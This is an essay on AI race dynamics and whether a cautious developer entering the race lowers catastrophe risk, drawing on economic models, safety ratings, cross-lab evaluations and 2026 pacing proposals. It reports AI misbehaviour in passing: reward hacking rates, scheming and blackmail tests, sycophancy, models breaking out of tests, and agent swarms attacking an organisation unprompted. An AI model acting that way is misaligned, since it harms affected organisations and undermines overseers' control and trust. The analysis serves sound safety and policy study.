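Extra money always speeds up the expected arrival of AGI, but its effect on safety depends on which side of that critical number the field is on. In a small field it can make AGI safer, because firms have room to spend on both speed and safety, while in a crowded field it makes the outcome more dangerous. A careful company that brings new investors into a crowded race could therefore raise the risk both by adding a competitor and by increasing spending.

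Gan models a case where each new lab brings its own compute, so total compute grows with the number of labs. In his illustrative calibration, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. Gan holds the total hazard at a given research effort fixed, so the whole increase comes from labs racing harder. Two labs put 11% of their compute into research that makes models more capable, three put in 50%, and four or five put in the maximum of 95%.

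These figures suggest that a constant 1 point of added risk per entry is too simple. The third lab adds 22 points, the fourth adds 6, and the fifth adds none because everyone is already going as fast as possible. Under the entry condition, a third lab with a 1 in 3 chance of winning would then have to be 66 points safer than its rivals. Their risk is only 53%, so even a flawless third lab would make things worse. The second lab adds the most risk, since a lab on its own has no rival to beat and goes as slowly as labs bound by a common rule. The first newcomer was the easiest to justify in the queue of entrants, but it may be the hardest if racing pressure builds up as it does in Gan's model. The case for the first entry in the example therefore depends on the assumption that each entry adds a small, constant risk.

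Competition can also produce too little entry. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that firms may rush to deploy because going first gives them an advantage, or may wait so that a rival takes the risks and they can learn from the result. Waiting is more plausible for ordinary AI products than for a decisive system, because nobody can learn from a rival's failure if it is a catastrophe for everyone.

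The best support in this literature for a careful entrant is the argument by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that a cautious public project could improve matters in some circumstances. UChicago Harris explains that a government-backed developer that put safety before speed could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more cautious. A private company that convincingly committed to going slowly could have some of the same effect. For such an entrant, the added-risk term, c, could even be negative.

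But that effect depends on how rivals respond, and they won't always slow down too. In Gan's model, if there is no catastrophe, every lab keeps a stake in its own business and the winner also gets a prize. When one of N equally fast labs slows down slightly, the others also slow down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times a single lab's stake. If it is worth less, they speed up. With two labs, any prize is large enough. With three, the prize must be worth more than 3 times a lab's stake, and with five, more than 15 times. So the more developers have already joined, the less a careful one can count on the others to slow down when it slows down slightly.

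## What outside evidence says about which developer is safer

A careful entrant lowers the risk only if it is more careful than the company it displaces. Outsiders can partly check this by reading what companies publish, testing their models and reviewing past incidents. None of this measures a company's catastrophe risk, r, because nobody has built the decisive system. But it can show whether there is any support for a company's belief that it is careful.

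### Two sets of grades

The best-known comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. The Summer 2026 edition, published in July, was still the latest in early December. Seven outside reviewers, including the AI researchers Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Yi Zeng, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, written safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and what the company tells the public. They graded against an absolute standard, so even the best company could get a low grade.

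Existential safety is the area closest to r. It covers a company's strategy for keeping very advanced AI under control, its monitoring of its own systems, its technical safety research and its support for outside research.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) read only the safety frameworks of twelve companies, the policies that set out how each will handle catastrophic risks. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For Anthropic, they used the May 2025 version, which the company has since rewritten.

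| Company | Institute's overall grade (score) | Existential safety | SaferAI's framework score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | D+ | 34% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | D+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | D | 20% |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | F | 21% |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | Not scored |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | F | Not scored |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | Not scored |
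| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | Not scored |

The two ratings have five companies in common and rank them in the same order, except for Meta and Google DeepMind, which SaferAI separates by one percentage point. Of the two leaders, both ratings put OpenAI ahead at identifying and assessing risks, and Anthropic ahead at governance, meaning who makes safety decisions and who checks them. The ratings therefore give some outside support to Anthropic's view that it is more focused on safety than the field.

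The two ratings are less independent than they look, because both depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), five of the nine companies completed the Future of Life Institute's survey, and Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. The five that took part also have the highest overall scores. Perhaps safer companies are more open, or perhaps openness itself earns marks. Taking part in the survey does, because the institute counts it as one of its 37 indicators. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method may underrate a company with good unpublished practices but a thin document, and overrate one that promises a lot but doesn't follow through.

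Axios also points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its worries. A severe panel would lower everyone's grade without changing the order. A panel that favoured the kinds of work that companies worried about AI risk like to do and publish would be more of a problem. Mistral made a similar complaint, telling Axios that the method penalises developers of open-weight models, which customers can download and fit with their own safeguards.

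### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Grading developers' safety policies can't show how their models behave. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their findings on 27 August. The companies have since replaced all the models involved, but the exercise is still a rare case of developers testing a rival's models.

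Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report Anthropic's half of the exercise in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. They compared four OpenAI models with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, mainly by having an AI system act out thousands of long conversations in invented situations. A second AI system scored the results, nearly always without being told whose model it was scoring.

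OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason before it answers, often did as well as Anthropic's best models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with plainly harmful requests, including for advice on planning terrorist attacks. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy (flattering users or going along with them too readily). In the worst cases, models encouraged simulated users who seemed to be delusional. Bowman and colleagues found no model egregiously misaligned, but found something worrying in all of them.

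The results from OpenAI (2025) were also mixed:

- **Conflicting instructions.** Claude models were slightly better than o3 at keeping to a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them.
- **Jailbreaks.** Claude models were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting prompts designed to defeat their safety training.
- **Invented facts.** On questions chosen to provoke false statements, Claude models refused to answer as much as 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less and made more things up.
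- **Scheming.** In tests of whether a model would deceive people to get its way, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 did best. Claude Opus 4 did worse when it could reason first.

Neither company could have been confident from these results that it was the safer one. Anthropic's own tests did not put it clearly ahead, which reflects well on its testing but weakens its case for entering the field as a careful developer. The results also varied widely among OpenAI's models. On Anthropic's tests, o3 often matched or beat Claude, while GPT-4.1 did worse on many of them. If safety differs that much from one model to another, a company's present models are a poor guide to the safety of a system it may build years later.

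Both companies warned against using the results as a ranking. OpenAI wrote that it was not aiming for "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons". Anthropic ran most of its tests in a text format it had built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes when using tools in about 6% of the conversations. Anthropic also couldn't see the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, and it left out o3-pro because the model didn't work with its software.

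The tests were also biased in the other direction. Anthropic had designed its blackmail scenarios around faults it already knew Claude had, and OpenAI's tests of conflicting instructions used prompts that people had found by attacking OpenAI's own models. Such tests are hardest on the model they were built around, which makes the other developer's model look better. Nobody has worked out whether this effect was larger than the disadvantage that model faced from an unfamiliar test format.

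The exercise also covered only part of what makes a developer safe. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models so the tests could run, and neither examined the other's security, managers or willingness to delay a launch.

### The same tests for everyone

It would be better for one outsider to run identical tests on many companies' models. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the safety start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker that does this in December 2026, covering 17 benchmarks.

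One outside test measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 did it 4.1% of the time, xAI's Grok 4.7 did it 50.9% of the time, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did it 62.8% of the time. Two other Google models did best on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's models were close behind.

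OpenAI could therefore claim to be the best at avoiding reward hacking, Google the best at resisting prompt injection, and Anthropic near the top on both. Choosing between these claims requires a view about where catastrophe is likely to come from. Reward hacking seems more relevant to the fear that a system will pursue goals nobody intended. Prompt injection matters more if the main danger is criminals or hostile states taking over a system that otherwise behaves well.

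### The attacks of 2026

Tests are artificial, but in September 2026 the Hindustan Times described attacks by several labs' AI systems that affected real organisations. The institute's reviewers stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so they couldn't have considered that report. The attacks count against any developer that had assumed its own models would never do this, but they are much weaker evidence of which developer is safer.

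The public learns of an incident only if a company puts a model in a position to cause one, the model causes it, somebody notices, and the company or the victim reports it. A simple count of publicly known incidents can therefore badly mislead people about which developer is safer.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Risky tests run | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Rate at which a model breaks out | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
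| Actual incidents | 10 | 10 |
| Share the company finds and discloses | 80% | 20% |
| Incidents the public knows about | 8 | 2 |

A company can have four times as many known incidents as a competitor, and so look more dangerous, even when its models break out only a fifth as often per test. This can happen because it runs more tests, watches them more closely and discloses more of what it finds. If the public ranked companies by known incidents, each company would have a reason to look less hard for them.

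Test conditions also affect incident counts. A company that asks a model to practise hacking, with its usual safeguards off, should expect more incidents than one that asks it to summarise documents. The counts are also small, so chance can produce a large gap. If two equally safe companies with equal exposure have four incidents between them, one of them will have at least three about five times in eight.

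The details of each case may be more informative than the number of cases. Anthropic's model looks less alarming than OpenAI's because, according to the Hindustan Times, it had mistaken its target for a simulation. But it could still reach a real company during what it took for an exercise, and Anthropic's staff were responsible for preventing that. Anthropic's case for entering the race rests on its own carefulness, so a lapse in procedure may be as damaging as a badly behaved model.

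### First place in a weak field

The highest overall grade in the index is a C+. On existential safety, the area that matters most to the careful-entrant argument, Anthropic and OpenAI tie for first with a D+. The reviewers mentioned some constructive efforts but judged them "entirely inadequate". They were also skeptical of the industry's reliance on interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and on monitoring the reasoning that models write out, because detecting a problem doesn't prevent it.

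SaferAI's scores are low for everyone partly because Stelling and colleagues chose a demanding benchmark, taken from industries with decades of practice. They also calculated an easier benchmark, the score a company would get if it copied the best provision any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion. That score was 51%, and Anthropic, in first place, had two-thirds of it. So even the leader had left out many promises that competitors had thought feasible.

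A developer that looks only at its safety rank can also miss a decline in safety across all developers. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. If all four became riskier by the same amount, the safety gaps between them would stay the same, but the public would be in more danger whichever of them won.

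The argument for entry also requires the developer to be much safer than the company that would otherwise win. Anthropic's overall score is 1.56 grade points above the average of the other eight companies. But if either OpenAI or Google DeepMind would otherwise win, with equal chances, Anthropic's average lead is only about 0.5 points. Most of the 1.56-point lead comes from the low scores of companies that may have little chance of winning.

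Nobody knows how to convert grade points into catastrophe risk, but the earlier illustration suggests how much safer the company with the better grade would have to be. In that illustration, the developer's risk had to be more than 5 percentage points below its rivals' 30%. If 20 of those 30 points would remain whoever won, the developer would have to cut the other 10 by more than half. A company with a C+ might manage that where a company with a C would not, if what it does better is what prevents catastrophe. But if the best current methods stop working on much more capable systems, applying them more thoroughly won't help much, and both companies will have nearly the same r.

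### The case that real differences exist

Even so, developers differ substantially. The institute's reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. They wrote that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI and sometimes dismiss them. Gray Swan found that some companies' models engaged in reward hacking more than ten times as often as others' on the same tests. If the probable winner came from the bottom of these lists, a company from the top could plausibly be much safer.

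Anthropic has the best-documented case. The reviewers gave it a B+ for sharing information, partly because it publishes the behaviour it wants from its models and the standing instructions it gives them. They also credited it with solid tests of whether its models can do AI research on their own or scheme against people. Of the twelve companies in SaferAI's study, it was the only one to document a post resembling a chief risk officer. It also published an evaluation in which a competitor's model did as well as its own or better. OpenAI's strengths include broader testing by outsiders and regular reports on how it disrupts malicious use of its systems.

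Anthropic has also shown some costly restraint, which is better evidence than documents. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, so it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. The same account shows the limits of that restraint. When reporters later asked Dario Amodei about his company's possible role in a strike during the American campaign against Iran, he conceded that he didn't know how the military had used the system.

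The grades also allow a rough check on the comparisons founders made when they started their companies. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, and OpenAI's overall score is now 0.27 above Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and Anthropic now scores 0.38 above OpenAI. Musk set up xAI after turning against OpenAI, and xAI scores 1.63 below OpenAI. The first two comparisons favour the founders, but by small margins, and the scores can't show how safe Google or OpenAI would have become without the new rival.

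### Whether an edge lasts

A new company speeds up the race as soon as it joins, but its carefulness helps only if it lasts until somebody builds the decisive system. A developer that started with a true edge of 20 points and lost a quarter of what remained each year would have an edge of 4.7 points after five years, just below the 5 it needed to justify entering. If it lost only a tenth each year, its edge would stay above 5 for about thirteen years; OpenAI, for comparison, is already more than ten years old.

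OpenAI has become more secretive and more commercial than the laboratory its founders first described, and its rules now let it relax safeguards in some cases when a rival has weaker ones. The institute's reviewers recommend that OpenAI stop letting its leaders overrule its internal Safety Advisory Group and that it align its public policy positions with its stated safety commitments.

OpenAI's record also shows some improvement. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), it scored 2.10, so it gained 0.18 points in a year while Anthropic gained 0.02. Its o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra models also did well in tests that outsiders ran. A company can weaken its promises while improving its models, and it is hard to judge from outside how far one offsets the other.

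xAI changed faster. Its score fell from 1.23 to 0.65 over the same year, and it dropped from fourth place to seventh between the winter and summer editions. Stelling and colleagues report that it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that describes a model's test results, although its framework had committed it to sharing such results. A draft of that framework had included specific capability thresholds, which xAI left out of the final version. Grok 4's results on hacking tests were above the thresholds in the draft.

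Companies across the industry have also weakened or failed to meet other commitments. Six companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, including Mistral, had not done so when Stelling and colleagues counted. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually gave up earlier bans on military use. A company may have good reasons for such a change, as Anthropic argued when it rewrote its pledge to pause. But Stelling and colleagues found that companies sometimes weakened a commitment without clearly explaining why, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the change was justified.

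Risk can also grow without any company breaking a promise. Williams and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate in their frameworks that they consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. Suppose each company lets a new model add 1 point of risk to what is already on the market, and that model then becomes part of the baseline for the next release. After ten releases the total has risen by 10 points, though every company can truthfully report that each of its models added only 1.

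Law may slow this process. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own published framework, according to Stelling and colleagues, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. The threat of a fine encourages companies to keep their promises, but also to promise less. Outside evaluators working inside a company might notice its habits getting worse before any document showed it. By December 2026, OpenAI had said it would allow this in some form, as thezvi noted in the AI newsletter *AI #197*.

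## What a developer should do when its rivals reason the same way

Outside evidence cannot show which leading developer is least likely to cause a catastrophe. A developer that still thinks it is the safest must decide how much to trust that belief, knowing that rivals with their own tests and safety teams believe the same about themselves. It must also decide whether to keep building.

### What to believe when a rival disagrees

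The economist Robert Aumann proved a theorem about such disagreements in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). Two people start with the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either has seen any evidence, then learn different things and update by Bayes' rule. If their new probabilities for a claim are common knowledge (both know both probabilities, both know that they both know them, and so on), the two must be equal. Each person's probability is evidence for the other, because someone who started with the same prior and reached a different probability must have seen something relevant.

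Suppose companies A and B both start at 50% on the claim that A is safer. A's private tests favour A by 4 to 1, so A says 80%. B's tests, which are independent of A's, favour B by 4 to 1, so B says 20%. Once they exchange these figures, the evidence cancels out and both should say 50%. If B's tests had favoured B by only 2 to 1, both should say 67%, so B should accept that A is probably safer.

AI companies don't behave like this, and they have some excuses under the theorem. They may have started with different priors, like the people in Van den Steen's model, or they may doubt that a rival's public confidence is sincere. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson address the first excuse in *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004), arguing that much ordinary disagreement comes from each person's prior belief that he reasons better than others. People object to such priors in everyone else, so Cowen and Hanson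 call the typical disagreement dishonest, though the person may be deceiving only himself. A developer fits this description if it dismisses a rival's confidence as what any company would say but treats its own as a finding.

Philosophers have mostly discussed disagreement between epistemic peers, people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Adam Elga argues that you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own. David Christensen defends a similar view in *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). In his example, two friends who have been equally reliable in the past work out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Neither has a good reason to stay confident in a figure just because it is their own.

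Thomas Kelly disagrees in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005). He thinks people should believe what the evidence supports. If one friend did the sum correctly and the other made a mistake, the first doesn't have to give the wrong answer equal weight. Kelly later gave a peer's opinion some weight, but as an addition to the original evidence.

Now suppose A estimates it is 20 points safer than B, and B estimates it is 20 points safer than A. If they give both estimates equal weight, each should put the gap at about zero, and neither can justify racing to displace the other. On Kelly's view, if A read the evidence well and B read it badly, A may keep most of its estimated 20-point lead and B should abandon its own. Kelly may be right about what each is entitled to believe, but his view gives them little practical guidance, because each will think it is the one that read the evidence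 well.

Trusting its own estimate slightly more than its rival's wouldn't be enough for A either. Suppose A needs an edge of more than 5 points, as in the earlier illustration, and one of the two estimates is exactly right. Then A's expected edge is large enough only if A is more than 62.5% sure that its own estimate is the right one.

### Are rivals peers?

Developers A and B aren't epistemic peers in the strict sense, because they don't share their evidence. But this gives A no general advantage in judging which of them is safer. Each knows more than the other about its own risk, and how much safer one is than the other depends on both risks.

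A may argue instead that B is a worse judge, and Elga leaves room for this. He says opponents on a complicated moral question such as abortion often disagree about so many related matters that they don't regard each other as peers. AI developers also disagree about related matters, such as how hard alignment is. But Christensen requires the reasons for discounting someone's opinion to be independent of the reasoning in dispute. Under that requirement, A can't dismiss B's belief that it is careful by assuming that B is careless, but A could cite a record showing that B's past predictions about its models were worse than A's.

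Some senior people already judge their own company as harshly as its rivals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that his company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. If neither company knows how to control a superintelligent system, the risk may be high whichever one builds it, and only slightly lower with the more careful one.

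A neutral judge would need to see both companies' private evidence and have no stake in the answer. Employees can see one company's evidence, but their careers depend on that company. Academics are more independent but usually have little access. Governments could demand access, but some want their own country's companies to win.

### If only the modest withdraw

A developer that takes the disagreement seriously may conclude that it is probably no safer than its rivals and leave the race. If only self-doubting developers leave, the most overconfident ones remain.

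An invented example shows when this makes things worse. Five developers each have a 20% chance of winning. Two are sure of themselves and will race whatever happens. The other three have doubts, and each adds 1 point of risk by speeding up the race. The average risk of the five developers is 21% in every row, so if all five stay, the 3 added points bring the total to 24%.

| Risk of the two confident developers | Risk of the three doubters | Total risk if all stay | Total risk if the doubters leave |
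|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 24% | 30% |
| 21% | 21% | 24% | 21% |
| 15% | 25% | 24% | 15% |

Withdrawal raises the total only if the confident developers are more than 5 points more dangerous than the doubters, and nobody knows whether they are. In the Swedish survey of new drivers, those who thought themselves skilful reported driving less defensively, which suggests that confidence is associated with danger. But people's ratings of their own abilities also correlate weakly with their actual abilities, so a confident developer may be somewhat more competent than a doubting one.

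A developer can't easily excuse itself with the objection that only overconfident developers would remain if it left, because that assumes it isn't overconfident itself. A developer that really believes it is average puts its own safety edge at zero, so by its own estimate leaving would sacrifice no safety and would slow the race a little. The objection is more useful to outsiders. It gives them a reason not to rely on appeals to developers' modesty, because the developers that listen may be the ones they would prefer to keep in the race.

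The opposite policy, letting in any developer that sincerely thinks itself careful, has a worse fault. Every developer thinks this, so the policy lets in everyone. The earlier queue of newcomers followed this rule. Eighteen companies joined, and when they were less safe than they believed, only the first lowered the risk.

Some of Anthropic's critics want a rule, with no exceptions, that no company may build a technology that might kill everyone, because they see no principle that would allow one company to build it while forbidding others. One version of the argument compares this to several people planning to murder the same man. Their plans don't make it acceptable for someone else to attempt the murder in a way that is slightly less likely to succeed. Defenders of a careful entrant answer that we have to compare what would happen with and without it, and that we can't rule out in advance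 something that makes extinction less likely. The two sides disagree about whether some acts remain wrong even when they reduce the expected harm.

The critics' rule is easier to apply because nobody has to estimate their own r. But if only the companies that agree with the rule follow it, the others again win the race. The critics reply that if a leading company shut down for fear of causing extinction, which no company of that size has done, it would alarm the public and its rivals' employees, and so might slow the others too.

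### The call to pace the frontier

In 2026, employees of frontier AI companies began asking for restraint that would apply to every developer. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement dated July of that year, had 1,386 of them as signatories. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the statement urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development.

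In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

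He also wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it. That is a good way to resist overplacement, because a company that treats a rival's accident as evidence about itself can't also use it as proof of its own superiority. Amodei had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

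- Each company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed to this whatever its rivals did.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis soon expressed support. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-level access, while Musk replied only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the full plan.

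Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had already said that America couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", which applies the first premise of the careful-entrant argument to a country.

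On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it calls for four layers of protection at each company: technical controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives their reports. It doesn't set a limit on speed or name a common auditor or testing method. Each signatory could therefore comply without learning any more about how it compares with the others.

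Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing down. A slowdown that kept every company in its current place would benefit the leading company, whatever its motives. That is a good reason for someone else to write the terms, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

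In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restated the case for Anthropic's existence. Amodei wrote that the company's "Race to the Top" means showing that careful practices are possible and putting pressure on rivals to copy them, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then usually take more interest in those practices.

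This version of the argument relies more on setting standards than on winning, but it still requires Anthropic to do more good by example than harm by speeding up the race. Amodei accepts that a leading company has more influence but also accelerates the field, and he says the strategy still works to some extent from behind. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) uses Amodei's admission against him. He argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better practices, and he thinks this is a bad trade-off if even the best practices are badly inadequate.

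### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers who disagree about which of them is careful need a neutral judge, and outside evaluators with real access come closest to being one. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had begun to receive such access. Anthropic wrote that evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate.

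CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms of METR's access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to publish.

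OpenAI moved more cautiously. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safety controls, and whether anyone monitoring a model's reasoning could tell. OpenAI has agreed to let them publicly describe the limits on their work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes this arrangement and OpenAI's agreements with three other assessors, but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

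These arrangements can correct a company's view of itself more easily than its view of its rivals, because an evaluator can compare two companies only if it has the same access to both and is free to publish the result. The companies also choose their evaluators. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

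A developer that sincerely believes it is safer than its rivals should expect to do well in a fair comparison. If it resists one, outsiders should trust its claim less, although it may also be protecting ordinary secrets.

### Promises to stop or to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and help it instead if the rival gets close to AGI first. The Charter suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival will succeed within two years, though OpenAI would work out the details case by case.

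The clause addresses the problem of modest developers by having a company that withdraws bring its staff and computers to the safer project, so that its departure doesn't simply leave more room for a careless one. But OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies. In September 2026, as Axios reported, OpenAI's leaders were speaking openly of the arrival of AGI, and OpenAI was still competing with Anthropic. Whatever formal standing the clause still had, OpenAI had not stepped aside under it.

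A promise of this kind would work better if it bound both companies and neither decided when it applied. Suppose two companies have risks of 10% and 30% and equal chances of winning, so the overall risk is 20% before counting the effects of speed. They agree that an outside examiner will decide which is safer, and that the other will then stop and help. If the examiner is always right, the risk falls to 10%. If the examiner is right three times in four, it falls to 15%. Even if the examiner guessed, the risk would stay at 20% and the race would have one fewer competitor. However, the agreement would give one company more power, and antitrust law might forbid it.

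### A common ceiling

Companies can also slow down together without deciding which of them is safest. On 22 November, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a level of capability that none will pass until they can monitor their models better. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that no companies had agreed to this.

A ceiling requires a common measure, and Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text (lower is better). OpenAI published figures for a fixed sample of its internal code. On a logarithmic scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki expects new capabilities to appear around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

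Perplexity has serious gaps as a measure. Companies use different data, so their scores aren't directly comparable, and it misses what a model learns after its initial training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz observes that scores changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved a great deal. So a company could stay within a limit on perplexity and still become much more dangerous. This is why Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with other measures.

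Altman called the publication a step towards common limits. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that he also took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that getting all the frontier developers to agree will be hard.

### When self-interested firms pace themselves

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, gives exact conditions for its finding that two profit-seeking firms race when the danger is low but may hold back when it is higher. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β, which is smaller than α. Safety knowledge advances at speed g, a fraction of the firms' top speed, and disaster arrives at rate λ while the leading firm is ahead of safety. If λ is constant, the results are:

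λ below (1 − g)(α − β): the firms race

λ between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α: they may race or pace

λ above (1 − g)α: racing regardless of the rival stops being an equilibrium, and pacing remains one

When both firms race instead of keeping to speed g, each one's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). Both prefer racing if the disaster rate is below this gain, which is the lower limit. The upper limit is higher because a firm that slows down alone gives up (1 − g)α of growth, without the growth it would gain if its rival slowed down too. When the disaster rate is between the two limits, each firm would be better off if both slowed down, but may still race if it expects the other to.

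In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1, g is one half and the disaster rate is equivalent to a constant 0.9. Pacing together is worth 0.40 per unit of a firm's starting profit, and racing together is worth 0.345. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.340, so it is better off racing too. Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms then give up less growth to match that speed.

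Hidden capabilities make pacing harder. Suppose each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, when the rival deploys its model. The firms pace until one sees that the other has broken the agreement, and then both race. By then the firm that cheated has a lead that its rival can't erase. The table uses the same values of α, β and g, a discount rate of 3 and constant disaster rates. In one unit of time, a racing firm multiplies its profits about sevenfold if its rival stands still.

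| Disaster rate | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | Pacing fails at any delay |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.1 | Pacing can last at any delay |

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their progress before deployment, for example through embedded evaluators like METR. Evaluators could therefore help sustain a pause even if they never determined which company was safer. OpenAI's perplexity figures could also help a little, since competitors could see OpenAI's progress from them.

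Both firms in the model know the true disaster rate, which is the same whichever of them leads, so what would change if each believed itself safer is a matter of inference. Such beliefs would probably weaken pacing in three ways:

- **Racing looks safer than it is.** Suppose the true rate is 0.9, but a firm expects to stay in front and thinks the rate would be 0.4 with itself there. It values racing at about 0.42 or more, against 0.40 for pacing, so it breaks the agreement.
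- **Waiting looks dangerous.** When one firm is ahead in the model, pacing can require it to pause while the other catches up. A leader that considers its rival careless may not want to let a careless company reach the frontier.
- **Each firm sees the other as the cheat.** If each overrates its own safety knowledge, it will think that it is within the limit and that its rival has passed it. It may then race in reply to a breach that the rival doesn't know it has committed.

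Distrust could also help sustain an agreement, because a firm that thinks its rival is dangerous has more to lose if the agreement collapses. But if a firm thinks its own risk is low enough, it will prefer racing anyway.

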